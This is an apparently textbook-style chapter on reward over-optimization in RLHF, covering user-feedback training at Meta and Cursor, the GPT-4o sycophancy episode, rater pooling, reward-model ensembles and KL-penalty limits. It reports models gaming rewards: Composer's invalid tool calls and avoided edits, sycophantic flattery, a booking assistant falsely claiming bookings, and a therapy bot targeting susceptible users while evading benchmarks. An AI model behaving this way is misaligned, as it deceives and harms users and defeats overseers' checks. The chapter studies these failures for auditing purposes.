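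A policy trained against a fixed reward model can learn to give answers that score well only because of accidents in the original comparisons. A fresh sample of judgments would reveal this, but it protects only against differences between the original sample and the population it came from. It doesn't remove any preference that most raters share.

Adaptive questions can also uncover real weaknesses that the original data were too sparse to show. Suppose raters prefer answers with a certain feature 60 percent of the time, but only one answer in 10,000 has it. Then 100,000 comparisons are too few to reveal the preference. Training might still make the feature more common, perhaps because it tends to accompany something else that raters like. If it reaches 10 percent of answers, a batch of only 10,000 comparisons will contain about 1,800 pairs in which only one answer has it. Raters should choose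 that answer in about 1,080 of those pairs, compared with 900 if they had no preference, and chance would rarely shift the number by more than about 40. A reward model refitted on these comparisons can then reward the feature itself.

### Experiments with simulated raters

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on four public preference datasets. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced the raters and labeled every pair. The offline policies learned directly from those labels. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge pairs of new answers during training. Both methods used the same loss, but on answers from different sources.

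At equal KL divergence from the reference policy, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, as scored by the golden model, and its best results were better on all four datasets. Both methods over-optimized, with win rates that rose and then fell. Online training used no further labels from the golden model, so its lead came from new answers.

To find the cause, the researchers saved all the pairs that an online run had generated, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. This helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, so more variety in the answers couldn't explain the gap by itself. Mild shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers only have to come from roughly the current policy. Training offline on pairs written by a much better policy, with labels from the golden model, also produced weak results. The smaller preference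 model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from that model's training data, a decline that fresh labels are supposed to repair.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments and found that a separate preference model is a key reason iterative methods do better than offline ones. Zhang's method fits such a model first and then trains the policy offline on its predictions. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a policy needs to learn from different kinds of answers at different points in training, so answers from the current policy aren't always best.

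Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did collect new labels, again from a larger model instead of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the larger model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, and the policies' true scores rose. For most versions, the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

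Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest labels. Restarting each policy from the original model was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. An auditor should therefore ask which model each round started from, because a policy can keep bad behavior it learned from an earlier reward model after that reward model has been replaced.

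In both experiments, the model that supplied the labels also evaluated whether the policy had improved, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's weaknesses would have counted as better. The results are good evidence that new answers and new labels reduce the errors a reward model doesn't share with the labeler, but they can't show how far training follows the labeler's own errors.

In an earlier Anthropic project, people supplied the labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described this "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave crowdworkers access to several model snapshots at once, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new model in each iteration. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic, and later Meta for Llama 2, repeated the process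 roughly weekly.

Crowdworkers preferred the online model, the policy trained on the mixture with newer data. Bai and colleagues cautioned that in one of their comparisons, the online model also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. A bigger problem for an auditor is that crowdworkers both provided the training signal and judged the outcome, so an auditor can't tell from their preference whether the policy had become more helpful or better at pleasing crowdworkers.

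### Love reactions at Meta

Developers of deployed products can also collect judgments from their users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so it takes about 100 million messages to produce 100,000 of them. The researchers trained a reward model on a million logged examples, 100,000 of them with a heart, to predict whether an answer will receive one.

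They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, varying only the weight of the Love reward. They compared these versions in a test with real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million prompts | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
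| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The aggressive model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. Both models trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

This happened because the reward model was trained on logged conversations, in which people often left a heart as they finished a chat. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message, and the reward model learned to predict hearts for goodbyes. It couldn't learn that those users had already decided to leave, so the policy earned predicted reward by saying goodbye to users who weren't planning to leave.

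The goodbyes probably account for very little of the rise in actual reactions. The aggressive model wrote about 21,000 more messages with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each of these was twice as likely to get a heart, they would have added about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest may come from the change in tone, since Han and colleagues found that the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

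Although the feedback came from users, this was training on fixed data, because the researchers fitted the reward model once to old logs. A second round would have let users respond to the needless goodbyes, and if few of these earned hearts, the reward model would have stopped favoring them. The cheerful tone would presumably have survived, because users did react to it. Whether the tone counts as an exploit depends on correctness, which the test didn't measure. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, and Han and colleagues found that the Love model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

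Another Meta project, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), did repeat the loop, collecting new data after each of 15 generations of a model for chatting with fictional characters. Paid annotators' rankings provided the main reward, because the researchers found users' behavior noisy even after heavy filtering. They also predicted whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. Engagement was the stated goal, so these results aren't evidence about accuracy.

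### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has shortened the loop much further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of people who use it for their work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. One cycle takes about five hours, so at full speed Cursor could release more than 30 versions a week, compared with roughly one new round a week for Anthropic's crowdworkers.

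Jackson and colleagues chose this speed partly to avoid over-optimization, since feedback on an old version becomes less useful as the model changes. In a test on users, edits by the updated model stayed in the code 2.3 percent more often, and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

The training also produced two unwanted habits. One was that Composer began to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its valid attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, and invalid calls are never penalized, so their share grows even though nothing rewards them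 directly. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other habit was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. The share of answers with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

One habit came from a fault in the rule for discarding data, and the other from a fault in the formula for the reward. Neither exploited human judgment, because no user had to believe that a broken call was good work or that an unnecessary question was useful. Both faults would have been just as harmful if users had judged every answer perfectly. Engineers can repair such faults without improving anyone's judgment, and an auditor looks for them in the code that turns responses into rewards.

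Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated test simply gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to get something done are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward alerts developers to a flaw.

This argument is partly right, because a programmer who runs the code has a better check than a rater who reads it for a few minutes, and a program that crashes will draw a complaint however confidently the model described it. But the argument covers only failures that users notice in time. Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole that nobody finds for six months looks like a success until then, because the edit stays in the code and the user doesn't complain. Jackson and colleagues make their claim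 conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and the reward may not do that when users can't see a fault. Even the clarifying questions, which users could see, came to light through Cursor's monitoring. Longer tasks may help, as the company expects, since users will then judge a finished result, but that result can also hide faults.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

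On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

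On this account, user feedback contributed substantially to the failure but wasn't the only cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes only the thumbs reward. It also doesn't say whether users were rating answers from recent versions of the model, so we can't tell from this case whether adaptive collection made the failure worse. The case does show that an optimizer can find a preference for agreement without annotators or experts, and that ordinary users' ratings may be enough.

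The checks before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because of the users' response. If the people whose ratings train a model approve of flattery, similar people testing it probably will too.

### Paid annotators and users

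The two sources of judgment fail in different ways. An annotator usually compares two answers to someone else's question. The developer can give annotators instructions, pay them to check facts, and correct their mistakes, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. But an annotator doesn't bear the consequences of the answer, and Han and colleagues argue that trained experts with guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

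Users know what they wanted and sometimes find out whether the answer worked. They also have their own misconceptions and, as Shapira and colleagues suspect, may favor agreement more strongly. Most users give no feedback, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two resulting problems. First, the data contain no definite negatives, because a message without a heart may have been bad, excellent or unread. Second, the people and conversations that produce reactions aren't typical, so a reward model can learn to predict who reacts instead of which answers are good. A policy might even learn to please a small group of users who react often.

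A developer who gives up comparisons can lose some information, though perhaps not much. When Han and colleagues converted a public set of paired comparisons into separate approved and rejected answers, the reward model's accuracy fell by only about 3 percent. That test used annotators' labels throughout, so it doesn't account for real users choosing which answers to rate.

### Reading the batches in order

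If the developer of the example run collected judgments in five batches, the auditor has evidence that a single dataset wouldn't contain. The records should show which version of the policy wrote each answer, who judged it and whether that person was an annotator or a user. For any suspicious feature, the auditor can then track how common it is in each batch and how often raters prefer answers with it to answers without it. If raters keep preferring those answers as the feature spreads, they approve of it, but if they start rejecting them, the feature was probably an error in the reward model that the raters didn't share.

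Raters' approval of a confident tone doesn't by itself make the tone an exploit, so the auditor also needs the saved policy from each round. Suppose 90 percent of confident answers to the 1,000 test questions are correct in the first round but only 70 percent are in the fifth, while raters still choose confident answers 60 percent of the time. Confidence has become a less reliable sign of a correct answer, and raters haven't adjusted.

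## Attacking one rater or a population of raters

The fifty raters in the example run won't all respond to a confident tone in the same way. One may skim, another may distrust long answers, and a third may know the subject well. A trick that works on one may fail on another. Attackers of image classifiers face a similar obstacle when a defender randomizes the classifier's behavior.

### Attacks on a target that keeps changing

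In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defense that randomly resizes each image and pads it with a random border before classifying it. A change to the pixels that works for one size and position may fail for another. The defense's designers had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left the classifier's accuracy at 32.8 percent. They thought attacking the full range would be computationally impossible.

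Athalye and colleagues used a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an image x that maximizes the classifier's average error,

E_t[error(f(t(x)))],

where f is the classifier and t is a random transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker samples some transformations, averages their gradients and changes the image accordingly. Accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero, although the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The designers' own attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as a trick tuned to three raters might work on nobody else.

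These attackers could compute gradients. Averaging takes more work for an attacker who can only send queries, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defense adds random noise to every image it receives. Against it, one standard attack, which estimates gradients from the classifier's scores, failed on 48 percent of small photographs with a budget of 10,000 queries. Repeating each query ten times and averaging the replies reduced the failure rate only to 44 percent with the same budget and 34 percent with ten times the budget. With the larger budget, successful attacks needed an average of 5,763 queries, up from 1,448. Averaging helped a different attack much more, reducing its failure rate from 30 to 12 percent with no increase in the budget.

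A defender can also add the noise to the classifier's output. In theory, an attacker can average the noise away, but *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found that this took an impractical number of repeated queries.

Noise can therefore protect a target in two ways. It can hide a weakness that remains in the average response, though an attacker with enough queries will still find it. It can also average out weaknesses that exist only in particular versions of the target, and no number of queries will turn those into a reliable attack. Similarly, a trick that works on one rater but puts off another is useless to an optimizer that needs approval from both.

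In RLHF, the reward model averages over raters' preferences. It is a single function fitted to everyone's choices, so it learns what raters tend to prefer even if each pair of responses is shown to only one rater.

### What remains after averaging fifty raters

Suppose that rater i gives an answer the score

quality + s + d_i,

where s is an error that all raters make about this answer and d_i is rater i's own error. Let these errors be independent, with variances of 0.2 and 0.8. If n raters score the answer, the error in their average has a variance of

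0.2 + 0.8/n.

This is 1.0 for one rater and 0.216 for fifty. Hiring more raters could remove the remaining 0.016 of individual error, but not the 0.2 that the raters share.

An optimizer picks answers with high scores, which can come from quality or from either kind of error. Suppose all three parts are normally distributed, quality has a variance of 1, and the optimizer picks an answer that scores two standard deviations above the mean. Each part's expected contribution is then twice its variance divided by the standard deviation of the averaged score.

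| Raters averaged | Quality | Shared error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

More raters lead to a better answer, which is a good reason to pool their judgments, but the shared error also grows a little. With one rater, four fifths of the error is individual, and a second rater would probably not repeat it. With fifty raters, more than nine tenths is shared, so whatever misled them will probably mislead others like them. Training on pooled judgments selects for errors that raters have in common. In every row, each unit of quality comes with 0.2 units of shared error, and only a change in the raters' shared judgment would alter that ratio.

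The fifty raters in the example run never all score the same answer, so their judgments are averaged over pairs that differ in a given feature, such as confidence. If 10 percent of answers sound confident, about 18,000 pairs differ in confidence, or about 360 per rater. Momentary slips average out over those 18,000 choices, but a rater's lasting taste averages out over only fifty people, and not at all if all fifty share it.

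An auditor can check how often raters make the same mistakes by having two of them judge the same wrong answers. Suppose each rater approves 90 of 300 wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve the same answer about 27 times. If both approve the same 60, some of the answers mislead people in general. Raters who work for the same contractor may also share a mistake that outsiders wouldn't make, such as a misreading of the guidelines, so the auditor should repeat the check with someone recruited elsewhere.

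### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

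| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the mean, one badly mistaken model can determine the outcome. The other two rules prevent this, but none of the three helps when all five models make the same mistake.

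In the experiment, a larger reward model replaced human judgment, and the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. When the researchers trained the policy with PPO instead, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely.

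Random label flips are individual errors, the kind that averaging removes best. As in the earlier experiments with simulated raters, the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so its biases counted as correct.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and made their reward models more varied. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of sixteen answers, they disagreed more than half the time in both preference tasks. Reward models built from the same language model shared more errors, so an ensemble drawn from all five language models worked better than one drawn from a single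 language model, and both worked better than a single reward model.

Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. The researchers attribute the surviving errors to patterns that all the reward models shared. The experiment doesn't show how much these patterns came from raters' preferences and how much from the models' similar designs and training text.

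Later work has mostly made ensembles less compute-intensive or more specialized. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several variants, including reward models that share most of one network, averages of separately trained models' weights, and networks that send different prompts to different specialized parts. These changes can make a reward model's own errors less consistent, but every member will still learn a preference that runs through all the labels.

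A developer could also guard against raters' errors by training each ensemble member on different people's choices. In the example run, five reward models could each learn from ten raters and 20,000 comparisons. If four models scored confident answers low and one scored them high, a cautious rule would stop the policy from exploiting that one group's taste. However, each model would have less data, and Coste and colleagues avoided this because it makes reward models less accurate. And if all five groups favored confident answers, all five models would score them high and the rule would not help.

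### When raters differ for hidden reasons

So far, disagreement has meant random error around a common standard. Raters also disagree because they know or want different things. These reasons, called hidden context, aren't recorded, and the reward model has to fit all the raters with one set of scores.

Suppose that answer A gives dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone and answer B gives sound advice. Thirty of the fifty raters know little about medicine and choose A 90 percent of the time. The other twenty recognize the danger and choose B 99 percent of the time. Across all fifty, A wins 54 percent of comparisons (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.01), so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.18 higher than B's. If the developer had fitted a reward to each group separately, A would have scored 2.2 higher than B in the first group and 4.6 lower in the second, an average of 0.52 lower across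 the fifty raters. Pooling reverses the result because each choice counts once, no matter how strongly the rater feels or how much they know.

Each person in the second group judges this answer reliably, but the pooled data can't show that, because fifty raters who each chose A 54 percent of the time would produce the same result. A reward model fitted to either dataset would score A slightly higher.

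A further problem appears with three or more answers. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often, let P_ij be the share of comparisons in which answer i beats answer j, and let r_i be the fitted reward. At the lowest average loss, changing any r_i slightly makes no difference, which requires

Σ_j 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = Σ_j P_ij

for every answer i, where the sums run over the other answers. The left side is the answer's predicted number of wins and the right side is its actual number, with one comparison against each rival. Answers with more predicted wins have higher rewards, so the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count.

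Training against a population of raters can put an inoffensive answer ahead of the one most raters prefer. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan. A blunt answer identifies the flaw, a vague one praises the plan's ambition, and a third is off topic. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40 percent dislike the blunt answer so much that they rank it last, behind the vague answer and the off-topic one.

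| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against vague | Wins against off-topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Vague | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Off-topic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward is about 0.3 higher for the vague answer than for the blunt one, although raters correctly prefer the blunt one by 60 to 40. Each unit of η then multiplies the odds of the vague answer over the blunt one by about 1.36. The vague answer gains its advantage from comparisons with the off-topic answer, so the developer's choice of alternatives affects what training rewards.

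An auditor can uncover much of this if the developer recorded who made each choice. In the example run, each rater judged about 360 pairs in which only one answer sounded confident. Chance would typically shift one rater's share of confident choices by about 2.6 percentage points. The auditor could therefore easily distinguish a pool where everyone chooses the confident answer 60 percent of the time from one where thirty people choose it 80 percent of the time and twenty choose it 30 percent, even though the overall rate is the same. The auditor could then ask whether the twenty know something that the thirty don't.

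### When the policy can tell people apart

A policy in ordinary RLHF has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only use tricks that work on average across annotators. It has much more information about chatbot users, because they describe their problems and the system may keep notes from earlier conversations. The policy can then behave differently toward different people.

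A small group of susceptible people matters much more when the policy can distinguish them from other users. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's answers to people with a gambling problem encourage them to gamble. Two percent of these users rate encouragement one unit higher than honest advice, and the other 98 percent rate it one unit lower. If the policy can't distinguish the two groups, encouragement is rated 0.96 units lower on average, and training at η = 3 reduces it from 10 percent of answers to 0.6 percent. Training would make encouragement more common only if the susceptible users liked it more than 49 times as much as the others disliked it.

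If the policy can distinguish susceptible users, encouragement rises to 69 percent of answers to them and falls to about 0.6 percent for everyone else. An auditor who read 1,000 random conversations would find about 19 with encouragement, down from 100 before training. About 14 of the 19 would involve the twenty susceptible users, but an auditor who looked only at the total might conclude that training had nearly solved the problem.

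Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces this pattern. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

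At first, every simulated user rewarded some kind of bad behavior. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to claim it had made the booking, since users couldn't see the error. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

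The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. They wrote notes about each user, formatted as a chatbot's memory, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when 2 percent of users were susceptible, the policy learned to behave harmfully toward them and appropriately toward the vast majority.

A note that calls a user gullible is an unusually helpful clue, so Williams and colleagues tried other notes, with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. The result also shows that the clue doesn't have to relate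 to vulnerability, as long as it predicts who will reward the behavior.

In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, and the policy could distinguish them only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. A clue that appeared in 75 percent of susceptible users and 20 percent of others would be much less useful if susceptible users were rare. In an evenly split population, 79 percent of the people with the clue would be susceptible, but if susceptible users made up 2 percent of the population, only 7 percent would be. If harmful behavior raised susceptible users' ratings as much as it lowered the others', training would then suppress it even when the clue was present. The result with 2 percent of users therefore depends on clear clues, and the experiments with weaker clues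 don't show that the policy would learn to target so small a group.

Standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeted behavior. The policy trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model. Adding safety data to training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. However, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which the filter often did not detect.

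The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore can't show how many real users would reward such replies, or how clearly those users would reveal it. They do show that a policy can be unsafe even when such users are rare, if it can recognize them. An auditor of a chatbot trained on user feedback should test it with the kinds of user histories that appeared in training and report results separately for each group of users.

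### People who label answers to their own prompts

Annotators can also reveal information about themselves to the policy if they write the conversations they judge, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts than when they label answers to someone else's. This effect would exist even if the policy learned nothing about the individual annotator.

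Someone who writes their own misconception into a prompt will still hold it when they judge the answers, but an independent rater may not share it. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it over the one that corrects it 80 percent of the time, and people who don't hold it do so 30 percent of the time. If the reference policy agrees with the misconception in 10 percent of its answers, the effect of training at η = 1 depends on who labels the answers.

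| Who labels the answers | How often the agreeing answer wins | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the prompts | 80% | 31% |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom hold the misconception | 40% | 7% |
| Independent raters, 90% of whom hold the misconception | 75% | 25% |

Independent labeling reverses the effect of training when the misconception is rare, because most raters don't share the author's error. It helps much less when nearly everyone holds the misconception.

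Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. It could fail if raters favor agreement mainly out of kindness, since an independent rater may be just as reluctant to see a user contradicted. A developer could test it by having authors and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers, then comparing the two groups on the mixed-pair bias statistic, which measures how strongly raters favor agreement. Asking each rater beforehand whether they believe the claim would help separate kindness from a shared misconception.

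## How far the policy may move: the KL penalty as a limit on the attack

People who attack image classifiers usually keep each change small. This makes errors easy to identify, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The KL penalty similarly keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, but some of the reference policy's answers are already wrong. The penalty depends only on how much more or less often the trained policy gives each answer than the reference policy does, not on whether the answer is right.

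Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's misconception in half of its answers and corrects it in the other half. A policy that always corrects the user and one that always agrees both have a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy.

### What 10 nats allow

Take any type of answer, such as answers with a false citation, and let q be its frequency under the reference policy. The cheapest way to raise this frequency to p is to scale all answers of that type up by the same factor and all others down by the same factor. The KL divergence is then

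p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the policy gives only one type of answer, and the reference policy gives that type with probability q, the policy's smallest possible KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q). Ten nats are therefore enough for the policy to always give a type of answer that the reference policy gave once in 22,000 times.

| Frequency under the reference policy | Nats to reach 10% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% |
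|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

An exploit that appears in only some answers requires very little KL divergence. In an earlier example, training at η = 3 raised the share of answers with a trait from 10 to 69 percent, which takes about one nat. All these figures are minimums.

Developers often average the divergence over prompts, and Aouad and colleagues define their limit this way. A policy with an average of 10 nats can therefore diverge by 100 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest. A limit of 100 nats is practically no limit, since it would let the policy always give an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10^43 times. The auditor of the example run should therefore estimate the divergence separately for each of the 1,000 test questions. If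 900 questions have a divergence of 1 nat and 100 have 91 nats, the average is still 10, but the auditor can use the separate estimates to decide which answers to read first.

The KL divergence can also be spread unevenly within an answer, because the penalty accumulates token by token while the reward usually arrives only at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the reference policy would write "never" instead of "rarely" a fifth of the time, always writing "never" at that point adds 1.6 nats to the divergence, however long the answer is. That one word may decide whether the answer is true, while a harmless new habit, such as opening with a particular greeting, could add more.

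Best-of-n sampling also moves the distribution of answers. Rank the reference policy's answers by reward and let u be the share that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, it comes to

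ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, which was enough in an earlier example to raise the share of answers with a trait from 10 to 81 percent. For n = 60,000, it gives 10 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, so in general the formula is only an upper limit, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values in examples where the true divergence levels off.

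### Plausible answers and true ones

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the penalty by treating the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence about which answers are good, and the ideal trained policy as the resulting posterior. Popular myths have a high prior because the reference policy is likely to write them, while an unusual but correct proof may have a low one. If a myth appears in half of the reference policy's answers and a proof in one of 10,000, a policy that always gives the myth has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 nats for one that always gives the proof.

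The penalty works far better against nonsense. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found was very improbable under the chat model they used as a reference. Using it in just 1 percent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would leave the policy no reason to make the change.

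Raters would also have rejected that nonsense. The penalty therefore works best against errors that only the reward model makes. It protects much less when raters favor something the reference policy already does, such as agreeing with the user or sounding certain.

The KL penalty can also slow the removal of a fault. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that near the optimum of a run with a KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return, which includes the penalty. The reduction is usually small. Entirely removing a fault found in 10 percent of answers takes a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, although removing one found in 90 percent takes 2.3.

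A reference policy trained to predict what trusted people would write is uncertain about those people, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves, for an idealized predictor of this kind, that a KL limit no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory could matter in practice. They propose replacing the rule in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

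### How quality changes with distance

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of answers changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized against the smaller models, and recorded the gold model's scores. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

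- Best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. The gain rises and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), then found that it also held for up to 60,000. They expect the second formula to fail very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

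The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delayed the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

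Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The example run, at 10 nats, may therefore have exploited the reward model less heavily than picking the best of 60,000 answers would. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

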